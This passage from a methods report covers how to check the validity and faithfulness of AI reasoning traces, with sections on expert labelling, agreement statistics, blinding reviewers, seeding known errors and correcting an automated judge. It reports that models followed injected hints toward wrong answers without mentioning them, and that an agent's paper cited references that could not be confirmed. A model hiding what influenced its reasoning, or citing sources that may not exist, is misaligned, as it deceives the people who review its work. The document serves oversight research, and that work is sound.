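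If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct, so the label "valid" is very reliable as long as the English matches the code. The label "invalid" is much less reliable, because Lean can reject a sound idea that is badly coded. In an audit before the final filtering, another model read 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed one of the 52 labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of those 20 seemed to have failed because of the code, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was a coding failure. Some wrong labels probably remain, because the auditing model judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound in each of the two largest classes of supposedly mathematical error. The auditing model may also have missed errors, but a developer who uses labels like these should have people check the "invalid" ones.

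Experts also have to check that the formal version means the same as the English. If the Lean statement leaves out a condition, Lean may verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, a second expert reviews each completed formal proof and corrects any remaining errors in meaning. Most reasoning outside mathematics and programming has no formal version to check.

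### A known final answer

Using an answer key takes even less work but, as with the physics solutions, it misses every invalid trace that reaches the right answer. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts read the proofs behind correct answers to competition problems in *The Open Proof Corpus*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores on final answers. When the researchers also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. An answer key therefore can't show which of two models reasons validly more often.

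Many errors in a reasoning trace don't affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which earlier steps each step of a trace builds on. In reasoning models, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. These percentages are approximate because an automated judge decided which steps were erroneous. They suggest that a developer who counts every false statement will find far more errors than one who counts only those the conclusion depends on.

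### Panels of experts

People have to settle the remaining cases. Large-scale human labelling of reasoning steps began with PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. It contains about 800,000 human verdicts on steps in models' solutions to competition mathematics problems with short final answers. Recent collections are smaller but harder, and many consist of proofs, which have no final answer to check.

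Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Hard2Verify* how long careful labelling takes. They collected 200 solutions by three leading models to recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, and their labels then went through three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, labelling the 299 traces needed for a 1% bound would take about 750 hours. If 2% of traces are invalid, finding 139 invalid ones would require labelling 6,950 random traces on average, which would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Under the study's strict labelling rule, a step that builds on a mistake also counts as wrong, so the 780 incorrect steps found are not 780 separate mistakes.

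Giving one verdict on each proof is much quicker. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection, who graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. The judges could abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs. But only about a tenth of the proofs had two judges, so each of the other labels depends on one judge.

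Experts also need a rule for errors that don't ruin the argument. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians to distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones in 888 proofs written by models, and to refer uncertain cases for discussion. One proof was meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. The model argued that any shortest curve must be a circle but never proved that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal gap. It also mixed up two sign conventions in an earlier step, which is recoverable because a small correction would fix it. If only fatal errors count, a proof whose worst flaw is a sign error like this one is valid. But the benchmark scores such a proof as incorrect, so a reviewer who reasonably ignored the sign error would appear to have missed an error.

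Experts should record their verdicts separately before discussing them, because only the separate verdicts show how often experts differ. In a pilot for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded 108 solutions on a scale from 0 to 7, then discussed any gap of more than one point until they reached a consensus. Discussion probably improves the labels, although it can also lead experts to overrule the one reader who noticed a subtle error.

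Help from models can make the labels less independent. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges o4-mini's summaries of possible problems in the proofs, some of which o4-mini had written itself. The summaries contained no verdict, and the judges' rate of agreement with o4-mini did not change significantly afterwards. Kong and colleagues showed their annotators more, including models' assessments and guesses at the first wrong step, but told them not to trust this information. If annotators still overlooked some errors because the models had missed them, similar models will look more accurate as judges than they are.

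Another way to save labour is to use people only for spot checks. *ProofVerifier* (2026) collected a total of five verdicts on each proof from three models, and people then audited groups of the retained proofs. Each group needed at least 30 human checks, and the required agreement rose to 90% by the third round. Agreement averaged 94.3% in the accepted groups. Such labels may be good enough for training a model, but they are weak evidence for a certificate, because people who agree with 27 of 30 labels might still disagree with as many as 24% of the labels in the whole group.

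### Altering a step to test faithfulness

None of these methods can show that a trace is faithful, because showing that requires removing or altering a step and seeing whether the output changes as it should.

If altering a step in the trace changes the model's final answer, the model probably relied on that step. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the alteration by redoing the calculation. The experiment also takes a lot of computing, because a model's answers can vary from run to run and each test has to be repeated. Testing each step of a 100-step trace with 20 reruns would take 2,000 runs.

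Nwadike and colleagues describe a dispute over what faithfulness tests show. Some studies found that answers often stayed the same after experimenters paraphrased the reasoning, cut it short or inserted errors, which suggests that the written steps had little influence. Critics reply that many faithfulness tests require a trace to mention everything that influenced the answer, even though an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the steps the model writes.

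Different ways of tracing influence can also disagree. Lee and colleagues examined a technique that hides one step from the model and measures how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change. They compared the results with the links in the text, where one step openly builds on another. For one model's traces on competition mathematics, the technique predicted those links no better than guessing that each step depends on the ones nearest to it. The text may misrepresent the computation, or the measurement may be noisy. Either way, experiments on steps are not yet a reference standard like a proof checker. The next section covers whether people can see causal links by reading.

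### How much reviewers agree

Developers often cite agreement between reviewers as evidence that labels are right. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of traces on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high by chance: two people who each flagged a random 1% of traces would agree about 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

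Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each flagged as many traces as they actually did but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Kappa can be low for good reviewers when nearly all traces are valid. The table compares two pairs of reviewers, each of which reads 10,000 traces. In the careful pair, each reviewer has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their mistakes are unrelated. The other pair checks only arithmetic, and half of the invalid traces contain some other kind of error.

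| Reviewers and invalid rate | Both flag | Only one flags | Both pass | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 50% invalid | 4,063 | 1,375 | 4,562 | 86% | 0.72 | 90% |
| Careful, 1% invalid | 106 | 958 | 8,936 | 90% | 0.13 | 90% |
| Arithmetic only, 1% invalid | 50 | 0 | 9,950 | 100% | 1.00 | 50% |

When 1% of traces are invalid, each careful reviewer flags 5.85% of them. Chance agreement is 0.0585² + 0.9415² = 0.890 and observed agreement is 0.904, so kappa is 0.014 / 0.110, or 0.13. The reviewers are as good as they were when half the traces were invalid, but kappa is low because most of their flags are now false alarms, which rarely fall on the same trace. The two reviewers who check only arithmetic have a perfect kappa but miss the same 50 invalid traces. A report should therefore give the counts as well as kappa, and neither can replace a reference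 standard.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. It takes the share of reviewer pairs that agree on each trace, averages this over all traces, and corrects for chance agreement using all the verdicts pooled together. If two of three reviewers flag a trace, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the trace scores one third. Different people can read different traces, as long as each trace gets the same number of verdicts.

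An overall agreement figure can hide disagreement about reasoning. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information before answering, researchers agreed with a labelling model on 84% of the steps in 50 traces. A breakdown by step type, apparently from an audit by a stronger model, gave a kappa of 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning. The paper attributes the low figure to the question of whether a passage of reasoning added "new useful information". Competent readers can easily differ about that, and would probably agree more about whether a step follows from the previous one.

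Researchers sometimes convert agreement into an estimate of accuracy. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had graded. If each judge is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − e)² + e².

This gives an error rate of about 5%. But Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because a judge had missed an error, and an error that one expert misses is probably easy for another to miss too. Suppose 10% of the proofs contain an error that no judge would ever notice. The judges would agree on all of those proofs, and an agreement rate of 90.4% would then mean that each judge is wrong about 15% of the time.

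### What wrong labels do to measured accuracy

Even a perfect reviewer will appear to make mistakes if some of the labels are wrong. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this for medical imaging. In one of their simulations, 1,000 of 10,000 patients were sick. The labels identified every sick patient but had a specificity of 90%, so they also marked 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients as sick. A perfect classifier flagged only the 1,000 who really were sick. Measured against the 1,900 patients labelled sick, its sensitivity appeared to be 1,000 / 1,900, or about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives the labels' specificity as 95%, but that would produce 69%.)

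The rarer invalid traces are, the less label error it takes to make a good reviewer look poor. If 1% of 10,000 traces are invalid and the labels are wrong about 1% of the valid ones, 99 valid traces are labeled invalid along with the 100 that really are. A perfect reviewer would then seem to catch only half of the invalid traces. Measured specificity falls much less, because a few wrong labels hardly matter among thousands of valid traces. In the simulations with 10% of patients sick, the perfect classifier's measured specificity stayed above 98%.

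In these examples, the mistakes make reviewers look worse than they are, which wastes effort but doesn't make a safety claim too strong. A developer who believed that perfect reviewers had a sensitivity of 53% would read about 570 clean traces instead of 299 to get a 1% bound. Experts can fix this by rechecking every trace labelled invalid, which is feasible when there are only 199.

The opposite error is more dangerous, and it arises when the reference standard and the reviewer miss the same invalid traces. Suppose 100 traces are invalid, and a panel of experts overlooks 30 of them because the errors are subtle. A reviewer who catches the other 70 and overlooks the same 30 will appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. A developer who then finds no errors in 299 traces will claim an invalid rate below 1%, although the evidence only supports a rate below 1.4%. Rechecking the traces labelled invalid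 would not help, because the 30 missed traces are labelled valid.

### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

Latent class models do without a reference standard. They treat the true status of each trace as unknown and look for the invalid rate, sensitivities and specificities that best explain the pattern of verdicts. (Correcting an automated judge's counts, by contrast, requires error rates that somebody has already measured.) For two reviewers A and B, the share of traces that both flag should be

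p × Se_A × Se_B + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp_A) × (1 − Sp_B).

The other combinations of verdicts have similar equations. Two reviewers produce four combinations, but their shares must add up to 1, so only three are independent. Three numbers are too few to find five unknowns: the invalid rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. Three reviewers produce seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Analysts with fewer reviewers can add a population with a different invalid rate, or use a Bayesian model with prior beliefs about some of the unknowns.

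Multiplying the sensitivities assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent once the true status of the trace is fixed, so if A misses an invalid trace, B is no more likely to miss it. If this assumption is false, the estimates can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces are invalid, and three reviewers all catch the same 50, all miss the other 50 and raise no false alarms. The simplest latent class model fits these verdicts perfectly with an invalid rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 100% for every reviewer, but the true figures are 10% and 50%.

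Researchers who study animal tuberculosis use these models because even the reference tests miss infections. Gomez-Buendia and colleagues reviewed 25 such studies. Compared with earlier studies that used a reference test, the models generally gave lower sensitivities for skin and antibody tests and higher ones for a blood test that measures interferon-gamma, an immune signal. Of the 71 analyses in the 25 studies, 49 allowed for related errors. Most of those 49 combined the skin test with the interferon-gamma test, both of which depend on the same type of immune response. However, allowing for related errors adds unknowns, so the results depend more on the analyst's prior beliefs.

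Errors in judging traces are also likely to be correlated. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models on 200 labelled proofs. Each model labelled every step correctly in about 72% to 80% of the proofs. If their failures had been independent, all four would have failed on fewer than one proof on average, but all four failed on 26. Either the models share weaknesses or some of the labels are wrong. A latent class model based on four such judges would probably overestimate the accuracy of all four. Combining different methods, such as a proof checker, a person and a model, makes independent errors more plausible but does not guarantee them.

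### Re-examining only the disagreements

In discrepant analysis, researchers re-examine only the cases where a new test disagrees with the reference standard, correct the reference labels where necessary and recalculate the test's accuracy. This takes much less work than re-examining every case, but it biases the result in favour of the new test.

*Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* (Cervera Barba et al., 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on grading medical records written by students. The model decided whether each record contained the items on a list and wrote out its reasoning. It agreed with the professors' original grades on 3,046 of 3,582 items, an accuracy of 85.0%. Three experienced professors then re-examined the 536 disagreements. They were only partly blinded and could consult the model's reasoning before deciding. They resolved 342 disagreements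 (63.8%) in the model's favour, which raised its accuracy to 94.6%.

The professors may well have been right about all 342, since people do overlook details in long records. But the model's measured accuracy could not have fallen, because nobody re-examined the items on which the model and the original graders agreed. Even if the professors had tossed a coin for each disagreement, they would have sided with the model on about 268 of them and raised its measured accuracy to 92.5%. If the model and the original grader were both wrong on 5% of the items where they agreed, the model's true accuracy would be about 90% rather than 94.6%.

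A developer can remove most of this bias by having the experts re-examine a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements so they can't tell which are which. If the experts had checked 300 of the 3,046 agreements and found no errors, at most about 1% of the agreements, or 30 items, would be wrong. The model's accuracy would then be at least 93.7%, provided the experts' own verdicts were right.

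## What human reviewers can detect and what should be hidden from them

Expert panels and re-examining disagreements help only if reviewers can find flaws by reading the trace. The evidence suggests that reading usually doesn't let them detect unfaithful reasoning. Whether they can detect invalid reasoning depends on who they are, how much they have to read, how rare the errors are, and what else they know about the trace.

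### Seeing what caused a step

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a trace caused a later one. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each solved 15 grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, which gave 30 traces. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model write a later "target" sentence again. The models ran without random sampling, so any difference had to come from the deletion. Another model scored how close the old and new sentences were in meaning, from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change. The researchers checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and found no scoring mistakes.

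Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin with that sentence deleted. They averaged 29.0%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Scientific training, education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

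Pooling the answers helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 produces that figure.) Reviewers can therefore agree on why a model wrote something and still be wrong.

The 4,000 answers are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover only 50 questions. If the share of correct answers varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, for example, the average would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and 29% would be compatible with guessing. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, but this difference calls for the same caution because the significance test accounted only for differences between participants, not between questions.

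In one sample question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Many readers would pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the sentence with the length changed nothing, probably because the problem also gives the length. Deletion identifies the sentences the model needs, so it may well miss sentences the model used but didn't need. A changed target also doesn't imply a changed answer, since the model may reach 540 metres another way. The 29% figure may therefore understate how well people follow such traces, but these results don't justify certifying faithfulness by reading.

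The 29% is not an estimate of sensitivity, the share of errors that reviewers detect, because the study's participants were not asked whether the steps were correct. A reader can check that 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 without knowing which sentence prompted which. Both models also answered all of the problems correctly, so there may have been few errors to find.

The study's use of easy problems and lay readers also limits what it shows about faithfulness. In a long derivation, a step may depend on an intermediate result that appears nowhere else, and readers might find that dependence easier to see. They might also be unable to follow the derivation at all. Levy and colleagues suggest that even exceptional ability would not help, but they tested no specialists in reading traces, and they did not train the participants or tell them which answers were right.

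### Who can see that a step is wrong

Expertise matters more when reviewers judge whether a claim is true. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 health questions from a public forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, with ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models about equally well. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete.

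Physicians rated accuracy and harm, while laypeople rated clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness, so the two groups might have differed less if they had answered the same questions. Both groups also read short answers rather than reasoning traces. Still, a developer who used lay reviewers' trust as evidence of sound medical reasoning would have seen no difference between models that physicians could tell apart.

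*Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that only a specialist is likely to catch. A couple who both carried a harmful gene variant needed genetic testing of their embryos. In two of three versions of its reasoning, the model concluded that ordinary IVF would be enough because the man's semen was normal. Doctors have to inject a single sperm into each egg in such cases, because stray DNA could otherwise contaminate the genetic test. The model's conclusion sounds sensible to someone who doesn't know this.

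Even a specialist can't see an influence that the trace leaves out. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues gave the three models medical exam questions with a hint that named a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. When the hint went unmentioned, a physician could reject the argument as medically wrong but could not tell from the text that a hint had produced it.

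### Transcripts too long to read

Most of these readers had a page or less to read, but an AI agent can produce far more. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes agent transcripts that run to hundreds or thousands of pages. In its main example, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research and write a machine-learning paper. It made 554 tool calls, started 79 sub-agents and generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read it all. Reading only the main agent's share would take about 70 hours, but it would miss the 89% of the text that sub-agents produced, including nearly all the drafting and reviewing of the paper.

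Transect, the software the paper introduces, helps people decide where to look. It places the whole run on a timeline, uses language models to label what the agent was doing at each point, and links every label to the passage behind it. In the example, models labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs and marked only two as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have had few ideas, or the labelling may have missed ideas that came up during other work, since each output could have only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a missing label is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. For the same reason, reviewers can't certify a passage as valid just because it has no error label.

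Reviewers also can't find some problems by reading the text alone. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the references in the agent's paper and could not confirm 18 of 46 in three public registries, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same problem. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a source, but a reviewer who only read the text would have had no reason to suspect the unconfirmed references more than the others. The software labels sub-agents by their instructions, so a reviewer has to open a sub-agent's own record to find out what it did.

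Analysts of long transcripts also choose the model that labels the text, the rubric it applies, the unit it labels (a tool call, a passage of reasoning or a chain of actions) and the statistics that summarise the labels. With three defensible options for each choice, there are 81 ways to analyse one transcript. An analyst who tries several and reports the most favourable will mislead readers, much as a developer does by sampling until the results look good. Analysts can prevent this by fixing their choices before they see any results, and then reporting how much the conclusion changes under other reasonable choices. Transect stores the prompts, settings and model responses so that outsiders can examine them. It also reports that about 82% of outputs got the same label in all five rounds of labelling, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

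Reviewers may also stop reading too soon. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review for radiologists, describes "satisfaction of search", in which a reader finds one abnormality and overlooks a second. Stopping at the first error does no harm if any error makes a trace invalid, but if only fatal errors count, a reviewer who stops at a harmless arithmetic error may miss a later fatal one.

### Errors too rare to expect

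People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six, and each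 of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be chance. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was part of a study, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap in miss rates.

Detection studies usually include many invalid traces to reduce the amount of reading, so they may overstate how many errors reviewers catch when errors are rare. If reviewers catch 88% of errors in such a study, 339 traces with no errors found seem enough to put the invalid rate below 1%. But if they catch only 70% when errors are rare, the same traces support a bound of only about 1.3%.

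Reviewers may be even more likely to miss unusual kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a smartphone game about airport security found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If a model made many arithmetic slips and very few errors of a more dangerous kind, reviewers used to finding the slips might be poorly prepared to find the dangerous errors.

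Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses fell sharply when people could correct a response they had just made, which suggests that many misses are hasty answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. Both explanations suggest simple precautions for a trace review, such as short sessions and a button for changing the last verdict. But both studies tested people looking at pictures, and a reviewer who has to work through every line of a proof may be less prone to the effect, or more prone because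 the work is tiring.

### Deferring to a machine's verdict

Reviewers may check a trace less carefully if they can see that an automated judge has passed it. Pilditch and colleagues warn that people can read too much into a model's labels, and the review of missed breast cancers lists anchoring, or fixing on an initial impression, as one reason radiologists overlook tumours. The harm can be hard to see in the reviewers' overall score. Suppose a judge flags 60 of 100 invalid traces, and reviewers read all 100 before and after seeing its verdicts.

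| Invalid traces | Reviewers flag, working alone | Reviewers flag, after seeing the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that the judge flagged | 42 | 57 |
| 40 that the judge passed | 28 | 14 |
| All 100 | 70 | 71 |

When reviewers see the judge's verdicts first, their sensitivity hardly changes, but they miss half of the errors that only they would have caught. Reviewers and judge together catch 60 + 28 = 88 of the invalid traces when they work independently, but only 74 when the reviewers see the verdicts first. Seeing the verdicts also makes reviewers agree with the judge more often, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

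These numbers are invented, and deference is not inevitable. The Open Proof Corpus found no significant sign of it, although its judges saw a model's summaries and not the model's verdicts. When the professors re-graded medical records, they did not record a verdict before reading the model's reasoning, so nobody could tell how many of their decisions in the model's favour reflected better arguments and how many deference.

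### What to hide, and how

Blinding means keeping from reviewers any information that could sway their verdict without helping them to judge the reasoning.

| What to hide | How it could sway a reviewer | How to hide it | What may still give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | A careful search behind wrong answers, a quick one behind right answers | Withhold the answer key and any score | The reviewer solves or recognises the problem |
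| Which model wrote the trace | Trust in a familiar name, or suspicion of it | Remove names, version numbers and system messages | Favourite phrases, layout and length |
| The automated judge's verdict | Deference | Remove scores and highlighting, and mix flagged with unflagged traces | A batch that obviously consists of flagged traces |
| Other reviewers' verdicts | Conformity | Lock each verdict before any discussion | Comments in the margin, or talk between reviewers |
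| The result the developer hopes for | A wish to please, or to prove independence | Keep the pass mark and running count secret | Release dates, or pay that depends on the result |

The final answer itself usually has to stay visible, because reviewers must judge whether the steps lead to it. They should not know whether it is right. In practice, a review could proceed as follows:

1. Someone who will not read the traces gives each one a random code and keeps the key.
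2. That person removes names, scores and other labels, and records every change.
3. Software shows the traces to each reviewer in a different random order.
4. The reviewer records a verdict and the first wrong step, and the software locks both.
5. The reviewer guesses which model wrote the trace and whether its answer was correct.
6. The key-holder reveals the codes only after every verdict is in.

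Clues in the text of the trace are the hardest to hide. A model may mention its own name, or write that all the tests passed. A neutral placeholder can replace the name, but deleting the remark about the tests might remove a step that the argument needs. Rewriting every trace in one style would hide more, but it might repair errors or add some, and reviewers would no longer be judging the model's own trace.

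The guesses in step 5 show how well the blinding worked. If two models wrote equal numbers of traces, reviewers who can't tell them apart will get 60 or more of 100 guesses right only about 3% of the time. But a high score can also come from the errors reviewers find rather than from the model's style. A reviewer who has just found three errors in a trace may correctly guess that the weaker model wrote it.

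The study by Liu and colleagues is a good example of blinding. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning for 200 fertility cases under three different prompts, which gave 600 traces. Two physicians, each with more than ten years in the field, first scored ten cases together and discussed their differences. They then independently scored every trace from 1 to 5. The researchers removed all model names and prompt details, and randomised the order of cases and prompts separately for each physician. The prompt with six carefully written examples scored best, averaging 4.18 for clinical accuracy against 3.85 for the prompt without examples. GPT-4o's scores, based on the same criteria, were all close to 4 and showed no significant difference in accuracy.

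The physicians might still have recognised which traces came from the prompt with the six examples, because those examples contained unusually thorough reasoning and the model may have copied their style. Both physicians worked at the same medical centre and may have shared habits of judgement. The model also received the doctors' actual treatment decision and had to write reasoning that led to it. The study therefore measured the quality of explanations for a known answer, which may differ from the reasoning a model produces while looking for one.

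### How much difference blinding makes

Medical studies show that knowing the outcome can change what radiologists see. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* examined chest scans of patients later diagnosed with breast cancer. The original radiologists had reported 35.7% of the 84 cancers visible on the scans. When three radiologists reread the scans knowing about the later diagnosis, their accuracy was between 81% and 90%. These three also knew to look at the breast, while the original radiologists had been examining the chest in general, so the difference overstates the effect of knowing the diagnosis. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of how many cancers radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the person checking the old scan knows about the later one.

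Across diagnostic studies, the average effect seems smaller. In the 1999 comparison by Lijmer's team, diagnostic odds ratios were 1.3 times as high when the people who interpreted the reference test knew the result of the test under study. The 95% confidence interval was 1.0 to 1.9, so the true effect could be close to zero. If reviewers actually catch 70% of invalid traces, a 1.3-fold increase in the odds ratio would make their sensitivity appear to be 75%, provided specificity stayed the same.

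Reviewers of traces err in different directions depending on what they know about the answer. Reviewers who know the answer is wrong will search until they find the mistake, which inflates their sensitivity for traces with wrong answers. If they know the answer is right, they may relax and miss more of the errors that an answer key can't reveal.

### The case for giving reviewers context

Blinding goes too far if it hides the original problem, the output of any tools or the rules of the field, because without them even an expert can't check many of the steps. Information that biases reviewers can also help them find real errors. The radiologists who knew the diagnosis found real cancers, and a mathematician who knows that an answer is wrong knows there must be a mistake to find.

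Reviewers should therefore see different information depending on their task. Experts who set the reference standard should have everything that helps them find the truth, including the answer key, but not the verdicts under test. Reviewers whose sensitivity the developer wants to measure should see only what they will have when they read the model's everyday traces. Giving them an answer key in the detection study would inflate their measured sensitivity if they won't have one in everyday review.

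A useful compromise is to record two verdicts. The reviewer first reads the trace blind and locks a verdict. The software then reveals the answer key or the judge's verdict, and the reviewer records a second verdict and gives a reason for any change. The first set of verdicts measures what people find on their own, and the second often gives better labels. Comparing the two also shows how much reviewers defer to the key or the judge. In the table above, the reviewers withdrew half of their correct flags on traces that the judge had passed, and only a record of both verdicts would reveal this. Reviewers spend more time on each trace, although the second verdict usually takes much less time than the first. Developers who can't do this for every trace could do it for a random sample.

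### Seeding known invalid traces

Blinding doesn't keep reviewers attentive, so a developer can check their attention by mixing traces that experts have confirmed as invalid into the ones they normally review and counting how many they flag. Airports do something similar with software that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have spotted a projected image, and they have to retrain if their monthly results fall below a set standard. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could audit radiologists with hidden cases like those in their study.

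The most useful seeds are errors that the same model made naturally, because deliberately created errors are often easier to spot. The developer should also add traces that experts have confirmed as valid, both to measure false alarms and to stop reviewers from recognising seeds by a shared feature. Reviewers can know that some traces are seeds without knowing which ones. The radiologists in the hospital study had agreed to take part. The developer has to remove all seeds from the count before calculating the invalid rate.

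A few seeds can reveal only a complete lapse of attention. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of invalid traces would miss all five of five seeds only 0.2% of the time, so missing all five is a clear warning. But a reviewer whose catch rate has fallen to 40% would catch at least one of the five 92% of the time. If reviewers must catch at least 11 of 20 seeds to pass, one with a 70% catch rate passes 95% of the time and one with a 40% catch rate passes 13% of the time.

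However, adding 20 invalid traces to a review of 427 makes errors much more common, which may itself improve detection. This helps if every later review uses seeds at the same rate, but if later reviews have none, the measured sensitivity will be too high. Keeping the seeds to about 1% of the traces reviewed would require spreading the 20 over about 2,000 traces.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeds help. In one experiment, people searched for two rare letters, and seeded trials raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly increasing false alarms. In another, the researchers seeded only one of the two letters, and detection of the other did not improve. If all the seeds in a trace review contain arithmetic slips, reviewers will probably get better at finding those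 but not at noticing that a model has added unrelated quantities.

The experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study of seven possible remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Seeds are therefore more dependable for measuring reviewers than for improving them.

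Seeded errors that are easy to spot test only whether reviewers are paying attention. Levy and colleagues included three attention checks in their test, and the 80 of 84 people who passed still averaged 29% on the main questions. To find out whether reviewers can catch a model's subtle errors, a developer has to seed errors that are just as subtle.

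## Using automated judges to reduce human reading

An automated judge can read far more traces than people can, but its verdicts are less reliable. Developers can combine the two by having the judge give a verdict on every trace and people read a sample. They then use the human verdicts to estimate the judge's errors and correct its count. The traces with both kinds of verdict form the calibration set.

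The developer can't skip the human reading, because there is no way to tell from a judge's verdicts alone how often they are wrong. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a similar limit for judges that compare pairs of answers. Their comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias toward certain styles of presentation, so any correction depends on an assumption that someone must test with trusted labels.

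### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 600 of 10,000 traces. If X traces are invalid, we expect the judge to flag 0.8X invalid traces and 0.03(10,000 − X) valid ones. Setting the sum equal to 600 gives an estimate of about 390 invalid traces.

| | Truly invalid | Truly valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 0.80X | 0.03(10,000 − X) | 600 |
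| Judge passes | 0.20X | 0.97(10,000 − X) | 9,400 |
| Total | X | 10,000 − X | 10,000 |

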